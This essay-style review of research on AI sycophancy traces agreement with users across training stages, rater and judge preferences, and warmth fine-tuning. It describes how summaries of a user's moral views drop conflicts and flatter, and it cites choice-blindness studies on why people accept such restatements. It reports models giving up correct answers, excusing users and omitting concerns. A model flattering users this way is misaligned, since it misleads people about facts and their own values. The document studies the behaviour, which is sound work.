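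Later stages of training can matter too. OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion test was 11.7 points, and it came in the final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. That training has no obvious connection with agreeing about politics or philosophy.

Yang and colleagues also ran the paired moral test. This table gives the percentage of pairs in which each copy cleared both people.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
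|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.1 | 71.0 | 47.0 | 60.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.6 | 81.1 | 87.6 | 87.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 76.3 | 97.5 | 99.4 | 99.7 |

The first column measures almost nothing about moral judgement, because before fine-tuning the models tend to repeat one label regardless of the post. OLMo 3 scores 98.6 by printing "NTA", and SmolLM3 scores 0.1 by printing "YTA". The same problem may affect the last column. The final Tülu 3 also answers "NTA" to 99.4% of posts where Reddit's readers blamed the writer, and it's hard to tell a model that excuses every user from one that just tends to print "NTA". The table does show that the three models were already clearing both people in most pairs before preference training, which then lowered the score in one model and raised it in the other two.

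The researchers then looked for sycophancy in the training data. They used pairs of answers that agree or disagree with a user to calculate a direction in the model's internal activity that goes with agreement, and measured how far each training text pointed that way. The supervised fine-tuning data and the preference data had similar average scores in two of the three models, and the preference data scored a little higher in OLMo 3. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many supervised fine-tuning examples as preference examples. In all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning, and many of them were conversations involving personas. This evidence is suggestive, since a text can point in that direction without causing sycophancy.

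Yang and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced models wrote many of those example answers, and that those models had already been through preference training. This is a serious problem because a tendency to agree could pass from human raters to a large model through preference training, and then to a small model through the examples it imitates.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result for OLMo 3, one of the same models. The researchers objected to its correct answers to multiple-choice questions. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after preference training. Tülu 3 became slightly less likely to switch, which agrees with Yang and colleagues.

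Blank and colleagues traced OLMo 3's increase to the models that wrote the preference data. For about half the pairs, the developers took every preferred response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and every rejected one from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, so that OLMo 3 could learn from the difference in quality. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to objections. When the researchers trained on these pairs with the labels swapped, OLMo 3 gave in only 0.6% of the time. Preference training can therefore spread flattery even when nobody preferred it and no individual example taught it. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and the response in those pairs never gave up a correct answer to please the user.

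The two studies also applied different amounts of pressure. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that sometimes cited invented research. OLMo 3 gave in to these about 60% of the time before preference training and about 64% afterwards. The objections in the other study were milder on average and concerned questions that every model in it could answer. This difference probably explains some of the disagreement, because a later training stage has less room to show an effect when a model already gives in most of the time.

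In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 copies of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. They argue that researchers have been measuring two behaviours under one name.

The first behaviour is leaning towards a claim already in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every model did this before any fine-tuning, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. The second is dropping an answer when the user objects. Models without fine-tuning mostly kept their answers when the user only expressed doubt. Fine-tuned models dropped theirs more often, even after supervised fine-tuning alone. Preference training then increased this tendency in OLMo 2 and reduced it in Tülu 3.

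Yao and colleagues also explain why counts of changed answers can mislead. A user's claim changes a model's answer only if its effect is larger than the margin by which the model favors its own answer. Fine-tuning made that margin two to twenty times as large, so a model may change its answer less often after fine-tuning while still giving the user's opinion just as much weight.

### What raters and automated judges reward

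These studies do not establish whether human raters want agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human ratings. In HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the response they would find more helpful if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena contains votes from the public comparing models. Community Alignment sampled raters from five countries to capture differences in values. An automated judge graded how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

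The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the more agreeable response was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable one was.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

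Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. In all three collections, the two responses most often agreed with the user equally.

The collections differ sharply on invalid moral claims. In Chatbot Arena, a margin of 23.4 points means that when two responses differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won at least 62% of the time, about the same preference as in the worked example. In Community Alignment, the less agreeable response had a slight edge, but this could be noise because some of these cells may contain little more than 100 comparisons. An automated judge decided which moral claims were invalid, and people might well dispute its decisions. Ana's claim that she was right would more likely count as contested, and raters favoured agreement on contested moral claims in all three collections.

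Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions will reward agreement more, because they share the beliefs in the question. The results for invalid moral claims fit this conjecture, since the largest margin comes from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts. The overall figures fit less well, with HH-RLHF slightly ahead. The collections also differ in their questions and instructions, so comparing them can't show whether the conjecture is right.

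A weak preference for agreement can still have a large effect if training optimizes for it strongly. When two responses differed in how agreeable they were, the more agreeable one won 59% of comparisons in Chatbot Arena as a whole and 52% in Community Alignment. Suppose a reward model turned each of these preferences into a fixed bonus for agreement. Under the earlier formula, a model that starts at 40% agreement would reach 49% with the Chatbot Arena bonus and 42% with the Community Alignment bonus when β is 1, and 74% and 50% when β is 4. Real reward models are more complicated, and some of this agreement is deserved, but the size of a preference in the ratings isn't enough to determine its effect on behaviour.

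Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write criteria for automated judges, covering values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B using judges that emphasised either one of 20 values or its opposite.

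After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases and the second in 36.9%, with a neutral judge in between at 37.9%. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10, and was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The effect was modest even though the researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to produce it. With 20 random values, the gaps went in both directions. The same study found a larger effect, across 14 models, from placing a matching user profile just before the question.

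### Training for warmth

A model can also learn to agree by imitating a tone of voice. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots and had the chatbots' replies rewritten to be warmer while keeping the same content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, without having anyone rank responses at this stage.

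The warm models' error rates on factual and medical questions were 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The difference grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, even without a false belief. Two models that the researchers fine-tuned on cold rewrites of the same conversations did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better, so fine-tuning in general was probably not the cause. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning, also raised errors, but less consistently.

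This is the clearest evidence that supervised fine-tuning alone can make a model more agreeable, because the researchers changed only the tone of the training examples and compared warm with cold. However, all five models had earlier training, which for most probably included some preference training, so the warm examples may have strengthened an existing tendency. Ana's message contains a disputed moral claim and a bad feeling, which is close to the combination that did the most harm. But the experiment used questions with correct answers, so it didn't test whether warmth makes a model more likely to endorse a moral view.

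### How far the results fit together

Much of the dispute confuses when a model becomes sycophantic with where the tendency comes from. Human approval can influence a model during supervised fine-tuning, through example answers from other models that people had rated. Preference training can also make a model more sycophantic without any human preference for agreement, as it did with OLMo 3. So the finding that models are already sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning is compatible with the theorem, which covers only what happens once rewards favour agreement. The finding does count against the simpler view that a model is balanced until raters make it sycophantic.

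There is less evidence on moral views than on facts. The studies by Shapira, Blank, Yao, Ibrahim and their respective colleagues all used questions with correct answers. For moral views, the main evidence on training stages comes from Yang and colleagues' paired test, in which one of the three finished models gives almost everyone the same verdict.

Model size also limits the conclusions. The models that researchers can follow through every stage of training mostly have 3 to 8 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that claims in the prompt affected them in much the same way, but they used only factual questions. The finished small models cleared both people in 60 to nearly 100% of pairs, while GPT-5 did so in 22% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 15%. Either larger companies train their models to do this less or their models understand the stories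 better, and outsiders can't follow those models through training to find out which.

Automated judges graded most of the open-ended replies, which also adds uncertainty, because a judge that has itself learned to favour agreement might miss some of it in the replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated their analysis of human ratings with two other judges and got results in the same direction. Their main judge matched the majority of human graders on 92% of a sample. These results are reassuring about clear cases, but moral claims on which people disagree are harder to check this way.

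Of the two behaviours that Yao and colleagues describe, the first is probably more relevant to a restatement. Ana has given her verdict on herself before the chatbot writes anything, and models lean towards a claim in the prompt even before fine-tuning. The second would matter if the chatbot first wrote that her views conflict and she replied that this was unfair. Fine-tuned models give up correct answers under objections like that, and there is no answer key for a summary of someone's ethics to show that the first version was better.

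## How summarising tidies moral views and how flattery adds to it

Even a chatbot with no tendency to take Ana's side could have made her views look tidier than they are. A summary has to be shorter than the conversation, and most ways of shortening an account of someone's ethics also remove conflicts and doubts. A model probably uses several of these ways at once, but they are easier to follow one at a time.

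### Selecting and merging

The summariser first has to choose what to keep. Ana made four claims, and her conflict depends on three of them: lying to people you love is wrong, withholding a diagnosis is lying, and she was right to withhold one. If the summary drops any one of these, the rest are consistent. A summary that keeps only two of her claims therefore can't preserve the conflict, and of the four ways to keep three, only one does.

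Longer conversations make this worse. Suppose someone makes 20 claims, three of which can't all be true, and a summary keeps ten of the 20 at random. Each claim has an even chance of being kept, but the chance that all three are kept is (10 × 9 × 8) / (20 × 19 × 18), or about one in ten. So even unbiased selection makes people look more consistent.

Models don't select at random, and a careful summariser could notice the conflict and include it, but models do badly at a related task. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 of them on summarising public opinion. For each of ten policy and technology questions, 300 people in the United States wrote their opinions. A judging model, which the researchers had trained on 3,600 human assessments, then scored how well each summary represented individual opinions. The summaries systematically under-represented minority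 positions. In that study the minority and the majority were different people, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the views of one person. Still, a model that under-represents the minority in a group may also leave out the one case that goes against the theme of a conversation, which for Ana is her brother's.

Merging saves space by combining similar statements. "Ana values honesty in her family" could replace her first two claims, but it would drop the claim that silence about a diagnosis counts as lying. It would also turn a prohibition into a value, which other values can outweigh. As a result, what she did for her father would no longer contradict anything in the summary.

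The software that Yun and colleagues built to map people's conversations merges similar topics. It represents each topic's meaning as a list of 1,536 numbers and compares the lists by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. If two topics score above 0.7, the software merges them and keeps the more descriptive label. This is a sensible way to avoid listing a hobby twice, but it would be risky for moral claims, because "I was right to hide it" and "he was wrong to hide it" are about much the same thing and could be merged.

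### Generalising and dropping hedges

Restatements also tend to turn a judgment about one case into a belief about a kind of case. Ana said she was right to hide a diagnosis from one dying man. The restatement "Ana believes in protecting people from painful truths" would also cover her friends, her children and her doctor's other patients.

Models often generalise too far when they summarise science. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Even when prompted for accuracy, most models produced broader conclusions than the originals. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The summaries usually left out details that limit a result's scope. A moral judgment about a case also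 depends on such details, like the fact that Ana's father was dying, and a model could leave them out to keep a summary short.

A model can also generalise from the wrong feature. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed nine models a user's past choices between AI assistants, in which a value always went together with a superficial feature. For example, the user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The researchers then swapped the styles and asked which assistant the user would choose next. The models predicted the choice that matched the value in only 30% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing them 40 past choices instead of five made no difference. Telling them to go by the value raised the figure to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

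This was a deliberately hard test. The past choices fitted both explanations perfectly, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting from the value isn't always reasonable. The newest models they tested were from the GPT-4.1 generation, which is now old. But Ana's two cases have the same structure as the test, because they differ in several ways at once. One secret was about illness and the other about money, and they also differed in whether the secret was hers or her brother's. A surface restatement would be that she accepts secrets about health but not about debts. Another would be that it matters whose interests a secret serves. Two cases aren't enough to tell which is right, so a summary that gives only one without checking with her goes beyond the evidence.

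Hedges are easy to cut because the sentence still makes sense without them. For example, Ana may think she was right and still feel bad about it. The summary "Ana believes she did the right thing" leaves out her discomfort, which may be her only sign that something about her judgement is wrong.

Models can also make people sound less sure than they are. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared essays people wrote alone with those they wrote with some or a lot of help from a model. Extensive use of AI was associated with a 70% change in the essays' stance, from for or against to neutral. A neutral restatement of Ana's ethics might be that she sees both sides of the question of honesty in families. That would also misrepresent her, since she took a definite position on both cases. The evidence therefore suggests that models often change how strongly a person's views come across,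 though not always by making the person sound surer.

### Adding a principle and choosing the words

The operations described so far mostly remove parts of a person's view, but a linking principle adds to it. The chatbot's principle, that care decides when truth is told, rests on a single case. What Ana did for her father would fit equally well with a principle about dying people, about parents, or one that lets Ana, but not her brother, keep secrets. The principle also hides the earlier losses, because when one idea explains everything in a summary, the reader has little reason to ask what is missing.

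The last choice is vocabulary. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons that people and models gave for their verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, and sorted the values in those reasons into 60 kinds. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. The difference was greatest on dilemmas that divided people.

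Ana's chatbot wrote about care, compassion and honesty, which are all on the models' list. Care alone accounts for 12.7% of the models' mentions and 3.9% of people's. Together, the three account for 24% of the models' mentions and about 12% of people's. Russo and colleagues studied models explaining their own verdicts, so this isn't direct evidence about restatements. But a model that often uses "care" to explain its own verdicts may well use it to describe someone else's. Ana never used the word. She might have said "mercy" or "cowardice", and meant something different.

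A shared vocabulary would also make different people sound alike. In the writing study, people who revised their own essays changed the meaning slightly and in many directions, while the models that edited the same essays all changed it more and in the same direction. The model-edited essays ended up in a region of meaning where the researchers found no essays by people. If the same thing happens when models restate moral views, they could describe two people with different ethics as both holding an ethic of compassionate honesty.

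### Inferring values from a month of chat

The study by Yun and colleagues is the closest of these to what happened to Ana, because a model described individual people's values and those people then judged the result. The researchers recruited 20 participants, with an average age of 23, through personal and professional contacts. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each to a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and was instructed to behave like a close human friend.

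The participants filled in the values questionnaire themselves, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, filled it in on their behalf. The questionnaire is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values. For each value, it gives three short descriptions of a person, and people rate from 1 to 6 how similar they are to each one.

In the interviews, participants first explored a map of the topics they had talked about, and 18 of the 20 agreed that it was accurate. They then rated several AI-written answers to five questions, such as what the wealthy owe to society, without knowing how the researchers had produced each answer. On a scale where 100 means "very much like me", answers that imitated the participant's chats scored 77. Answers based only on their questionnaire scores got 73, answers based on random values got 51, and answers from a model instructed to be the participant's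 opposite got 35.

In the final stage, a blind comparison, each participant saw two charts of the 19 values, one from their own questionnaire and one from the model's answers, and chose the one that described them better. Fifteen chose their own and five chose the model's. Some of the five had reason to doubt their own answers. One realised that she had misread some questions, and a Korean participant thought that she had stuck to the middle of the scale out of cultural habit. On individual questions, the model gave the same score as the participant 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time.

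By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, and seven agreed that it can have them. At least eight of the 13 agreed even though they had preferred the chart from their own answers to the model's portrait. Yun and colleagues treat such judgments as evidence of how people perceive the model, rather than of how accurate it is. Participants had already read the model's explanations when they made these judgments, and some had changed their minds about themselves as a result.

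Several of the model's mistakes look like the operations described above. One man rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because he had never talked about it. The model took his silence to mean that he cared little about it, though he then decided the model was right. Another man rated being wealthy 5, and the model gave it 2, partly because he had enjoyed a cheap kebab. A woman had told the chatbot that she lives as if she were embarrassed to exist. The model gave never being shamed the highest rating, with 95% confidence, but she gave it 3 and said she doesn't really care what others think of her. The model had merged private shame with fear for one's public image.

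Linking scattered remarks sometimes worked well. One man had talked about strategy games, the risks of AI and his plans for law school, and the model inferred from these remarks that national security matters to him. Its score of 5 matched his own, and he was impressed that it had not given a 6.

### More consistent than the person

On 8 of the 19 values, the model's answers were more consistent with one another than the participants' own answers were. The measure is Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who score high on one of the three items for a value also score high on the other two. If the three items vary equally, then

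alpha = 3r / (1 + 2r)

where r is the average correlation between pairs of items. A correlation of 0.5 gives an alpha of 0.75, and a perfect correlation gives 1.

The table shows the eight values. Weighted kappa measures how well the model's answers agreed with the participant's beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Value | Alpha, people | Alpha, model | Model within one point | Weighted kappa |
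|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for those close to you | 0.65 | 0.80 | 76.2% | 0.33 |
| Being dependable | 0.48 | 0.83 | 79.4% | 0.24 |
| Not upsetting others | 0.72 | 0.88 | 57.1% | 0.37 |
| Freedom of action | 0.36 | 0.59 | 73.0% | 0.32 |
| Security of society | 0.71 | 0.79 | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Equality and justice | 0.76 | 0.90 | 57.1% | 0.35 |
| Protecting nature | 0.73 | 0.84 | 69.8% | 0.26 |
| Tolerance | 0.29 | 0.67 | 76.2% | 0.19 |
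| *Average of these eight* | 0.59 | 0.79 | 67.9% | 0.27 |
| *Average of the other eleven* | 0.69 | 0.52 | 60.5% | 0.24 |

One explanation is that the model may capture a person's values more accurately than a questionnaire does. People misread questions, get tired and interpret the scale differently from one item to the next, and a model that works from a month of conversation might avoid these errors. Yun and colleagues suggest that, for about half of the values, chats can yield assessments as consistent as those from an established questionnaire.

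The other explanation is that the model formed one impression of each person and repeated it. Suppose it gives one participant a 5 on all three tolerance items, another a 4 on all three and a third a 3. Alpha is then a perfect 1, whether or not any of the scores is right. The items cover being tolerant towards all kinds of groups, listening to people who are different, and accepting people despite disagreeing with them. Someone could easily be good at the first and bad at the third, and giving that person the same score on all three would remove a real difference.

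Insight should make the model's answers match people's own better on the eight values, but they match only slightly better, with a gap in kappa of 0.03. The model could also be highly consistent and still agree poorly with people, as it did on the security of society, where alpha was 0.79 and kappa 0.08. Agreement was best on humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41), and on both the model was less consistent than people were.

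This comparison may be unfair to the model because it uses people's answers as the standard, and those answers may be noisy. Under standard measurement-error theory, even a perfect assessment of someone's tolerance could correlate with their questionnaire score at only about 0.54, the square root of 0.29. But this calculation assumes that the differences between a person's three answers are noise rather than real distinctions, which is the point in question.

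The way the model answered the questionnaire doesn't settle it either. The software sent items in separate batches of five to ten so that answers in one batch could not influence another. The questionnaire also mixes the values, with an item about being shamed followed by one about looking for new things to do, which makes it less likely that the model simply copied its earlier answers. But every batch drew on the same chat history, so the model could have formed the same overall impression each time. All five of the questionnaire's values about caring for others, for humanity and for nature are among the eight, as one would expect if the model had a general sense of how kind each person was. That is only a guess, and it doesn't explain the other three.

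There is also good evidence that the model does not smooth everything. On wealth, its alpha was −0.12, compared with 0.60 for people. It gave different scores for wanting the power that money brings, wanting to be rich, and wanting to show it, whereas people tended to give all three similar scores. On the eleven other values, the model was less consistent than people on nine and level with them on two. Averaged over all 19 values, the model's answers were about as consistent as people's. With only 20 participants, some of the differences for single values may be due to chance.

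Repeated impressions most likely account for part of the extra consistency on some values, but nobody can tell how much from these figures. Alpha also measures something different from imposed coherence. It compares answers to similar questions across a group of people, while Ana's conflict is between a rule and a case. None of the studies in this section directly measures how much coherence a model adds when it restates someone's moral views.

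### Where flattery comes in

The need to be brief doesn't determine which of Ana's claims to drop. Two of the possible three-claim summaries are equally short and equally consistent:

- Lying to people you love is wrong, Ana was right to hide the diagnosis, and her brother was wrong to hide his debts.
- Lying to people you love is wrong, withholding a diagnosis is lying, and her brother was wrong to hide his debts.

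The first clears her, and the second implies that she wronged her father. A tendency to side with the user would favour the first, so sycophancy can affect a summary that contains no praise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count leaving out relevant concerns as a form of sycophancy, alongside explicit agreement.

Sycophancy can also preserve the user's framing of the question. If Ana presents her story as one about sparing her father pain, the summary is likely to be about sparing people pain, although her father might have told it as a story about losing the chance to say goodbye. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) examined 308,210 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025, nearly all with Claude 3.5 or Claude 3 Opus. In 64.3% of them, they found user values that Claude could respond to. Claude supported those values in about two-thirds of these cases,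 reframed them in about a tenth and resisted them in about a twelfth. In 20.1% of the supportive exchanges where the user showed a value, Claude expressed the same value.

Repeating a person's value back to them is often just good listening, and any restatement involves some repetition. Huang and colleagues leave open whether it was appropriate or sycophantic. Repetition becomes a problem when the model repeats the value the user would like to be judged by and leaves out others the user expressed. Ana expressed a strict view of honesty when she talked about her brother.

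The model's praise then covers whatever it has added. The chatbot called Ana's ethic thoughtful, but it had largely written that ethic itself. If it had written "Ana has thoughtfully concluded that withholding a diagnosis is lying", the compliment would at least have been about something she said. Instead, she can't reject the principle without also turning down the compliment, which may be one reason people accept such summaries.

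Training could strengthen this combination. The covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues applies to leaving out a conflict as much as to agreeing with the user. If human or automated judges prefer summaries without the conflict, training on their preferences should make the omission more common. This is an inference, since Shapira and colleagues tested the theorem only on agreement with factual errors. Judges could plausibly have this preference because a summary without the conflict is shorter and spares the user an awkward moment, and even a preference based purely on style could teach the model to flatter.

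A result from a training experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues is consistent with this. Automated judges emphasised or suppressed 20 values, one of which was "narrative integrity". Emphasising it produced 4.66 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it, the second-largest gap of the 20, after supportiveness. The researchers attribute this to criteria that reward going along with the user's narrative. The experiment used one small model and no summaries, but it suggests that respect for a person's story and agreement with the person can be hard to separate in training.

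### When the software stores the summary

A summary in a chat has little effect after the chat ends, but one saved in a user profile can affect later advice on questions the person hadn't thought of when the model wrote the summary.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how user profiles affect 14 models' agreement with users. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each designed to lead a model to agree with a doubtful claim. The claims concerned facts, morality or the users' views of themselves. The models answered each message with and without a one-paragraph user profile directly before it. An automated judge decided whether the model had agreed where it should have corrected, qualified or resisted the claim.

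A matching profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of some other user made little difference, so the increase didn't come merely from having a profile in the prompt.

The profile had less effect when the researchers put a long series of unrelated science and coding questions between it and the message. The rate was then only 2.42 points higher than with no added context. A long conversation in character for the user raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.55 points without any profile, even when the conversation came from a different invented user. The average effect of a profile was almost the same however important the matter was.

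Jain and colleagues (2026), whose work Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite, also found that models agree more with users when they can draw on earlier conversations or a memory profile of the user. Neither finding shows that tidy profiles are worse than untidy ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used profiles of invented people and did not vary how coherent those people's views were.

There is some reason to expect that it matters, because models respond to how certain a user sounds. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, added a sentence to each prompt that leaned towards or away from a particular answer, with varying degrees of certainty. Their score is

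S = log₁₀(P(answer | user leans towards it) / P(answer | user leans away from it))

where each P is the share of prompts on which the model gives that answer. A small constant, left out here, prevents division by zero. A model that ignores the user's opinion scores 0, and one that is ten times as likely to give an answer when the user leans towards it scores 1.

On posts from r/AmITheAsshole, all six models scored above 0. With plain statements of opinion, Mistral Large 3 scored 0.54 when the user was tentative and 0.70 when the user was certain. These scores mean it was about 3.5 times as likely to blame the writer after a tentative suggestion of blame as after a tentative suggestion of innocence, and five times as likely when the suggestions were firm. Scores generally rose with the user's certainty in the other models and on other kinds of question too, although Claude Haiku 4.5 tended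 to move against very certain users on debate topics.

Together, these results suggest how a tidy profile could make a model agree with the user more later on. Suppose the summary leaves out Ana's doubts about her father, and her profile contains a firm principle where she had expressed an uneasy verdict. A model that reads the profile may treat her as more certain than she is and agree with her more readily. This is an inference, because Bhalla and Gligorić varied an opinion about the question at hand, not a stored description of the user.

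Suppose Ana returns months later and asks whether she should tell her husband about debts of her own, when telling him would only worry him. Her profile describes an ethic of compassionate honesty, in which when to tell the truth depends on care for the other person. A model could reasonably conclude that staying silent would fit her values. But in the original conversation, she said her brother was wrong to do the same thing.

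## Why people accept a restatement as their own

The obvious safeguard against a bad summary is to show it to Ana and let her correct it, as OpenAI already lets ChatGPT users do with their memory summaries. This works only if Ana compares the summary with what she thinks, notices any difference, and minds it enough to object. In about twenty years of studies, mostly without AI, psychologists have found that people often don't notice such differences.

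### Choice blindness

Choice blindness is the failure to notice a mismatch between a choice and its outcome. In the first experiment on it, people looked at pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in three of 15 trials used a card trick to hand them the rejected one instead. People missed 87% of these swaps at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, and some justified their choice by features that only the rejected face had.

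Most people care more about their moral views than about strangers' faces, so they might be harder to fool about ethics. To find out, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, surveyed 160 people walking through a park. About half rated their agreement with 12 general moral principles from 1 to 9, and the rest did the same for 12 issues then in the Swedish news. The statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to stronger glue there and came off, revealing the same statements, some of them reversed, beside the participants' unchanged marks. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should not monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should.

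Participants read aloud and explained three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. After each reading, the experimenter repeated the position as a question beginning "so you do agree that" or "so you don't agree that", much as a chatbot might.

Participants noticed 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed issues at the time. A few more said afterwards that something had felt wrong. 69% of participants missed at least one of their two reversals. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. For 53% of participants, all three agreed that at least one explanation argued for the opposite of the participant's own view.

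Politeness probably doesn't explain much of this. The experimenters had told people that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions, and those who noticed a reversal said they must have misread the question. The opinions weren't mostly lukewarm either, since the answers in missed reversals were on average more than two points from the neutral midpoint. Hall and colleagues suggest that people may be more open to changing their minds than surveys can show. They don't conclude that the original attitudes were unreal, because that would imply that half the population has no views on the main moral issues of the day.

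Ana may be more critical than the participants in the experiment, because she knows that a chatbot wrote her summary, whereas they saw what looked like their own marks on their own survey. But most summaries contain smaller and less visible errors than a reversed statement. The two-sentence summary that leaves out what she did for her father contains no false sentence, so she would have to remember what is missing. The choice-blindness experiments altered what people had said rather than leaving parts of it out, so they may underestimate how easily people miss an omission.

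### What people believe a week later

A missed error would matter less if people went back to their original views. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues tested this in two tablet-survey experiments with 140 and 232 participants (*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, 2018). People marked their agreement with 12 policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. The software then moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only read the displayed answers aloud, and the other half also explained them. Everyone could change an answer by pressing a button. They rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later.

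Participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. A week later, they were still on the opposite side from their original view for 41% of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second. For answers the software had not altered, the figures were 12% and 17%.

That comparison may exaggerate the effect, because people were more likely to accept an alteration if they were already unsure. The software chose at random which answers to alter, so a fairer test compares all the altered answers, including those that people corrected, with the unaltered ones. On this measure, altering an answer moved opinions by 12 or 13 points after a few minutes and still by about 5 and 7 points after a week.

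Having to explain a false answer strengthened its effect. Across both experiments, people who accepted an alteration moved about ten points further if they also gave reasons for it, and there was no clear sign that this extra shift faded faster. Chatbots often ask people to say more. If Ana's chatbot asks why care matters so much to her decisions about honesty, her answer may help convince her that it does. She might then hold the principle a week later, and anyone who then checked the summary with her would conclude that the chatbot had been right all along.

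False feedback can also affect what people remember. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it, and the researchers secretly changed some of their answers. Most of those who accepted a false answer later remembered the film as that answer described it. Ana's judgement of herself depends partly on her memories of her father's illness, so restating that story could matter as much as restating her principles.

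The results from politics are mixed. Before a Swedish election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's survey answers to put them in the opposing political camp, then summarised the altered answers as a score. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* reports that this shifted how some of them intended to vote. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, conducted in Argentina, found no change in voting intentions. Its participants were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration, so some people may sense that something is wrong without being able to identify what.

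### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

People can also accept a summary because it is too general to be wrong. The classic demonstration is *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949). The psychologist Forer gave 39 students a personality test and a week later handed each of them a typed sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical, with 13 statements taken mostly from a newsstand astrology book. Before the students learned this, they rated the sketch and the test from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect) and marked each statement as true, false or uncertain.

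Thirty-four of the 39 gave the sketch a 4 or 5, and the average rating was about 4.3. They accepted an average of 10.2 of the 13 statements. All but one accepted that they sometimes seriously doubt whether they have done the right thing. That would also be true of Ana, but she would learn almost nothing about her ethics from it. Only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. Even the harshest critic, who accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, rated the test itself at 4. Forer concluded that people are more easily misled when they judge a whole description than when they judge it one statement at a time.

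This tendency, called the Barnum effect, could explain why "a thoughtful ethic of compassionate honesty" sounds right to Ana. Most people think they are honest and kind, so few would reject the description. But unlike Forer's sketch, the chatbot's reply drew on what she had told it, so she may have had better reasons for recognising herself in it.

The closest studies involving AI concern predictions rather than descriptions of someone's ethics. In an experiment with fictitious predictions, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) found that people rated positive ones as more valid, personal, reliable and useful. If praise has the same effect in a summary of someone's ethics, it pleases the reader and also makes the rest of the summary seem more accurate. *Divination by Prompt* (2026), a study of fortune-telling with DeepSeek on Chinese social media, attributes reports of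 "scarily" accurate readings largely to the Barnum effect and confirmation bias. It also notes that people are more likely to post about a striking success than a miss. Because the study was observational, it can't show how much each factor contributes.

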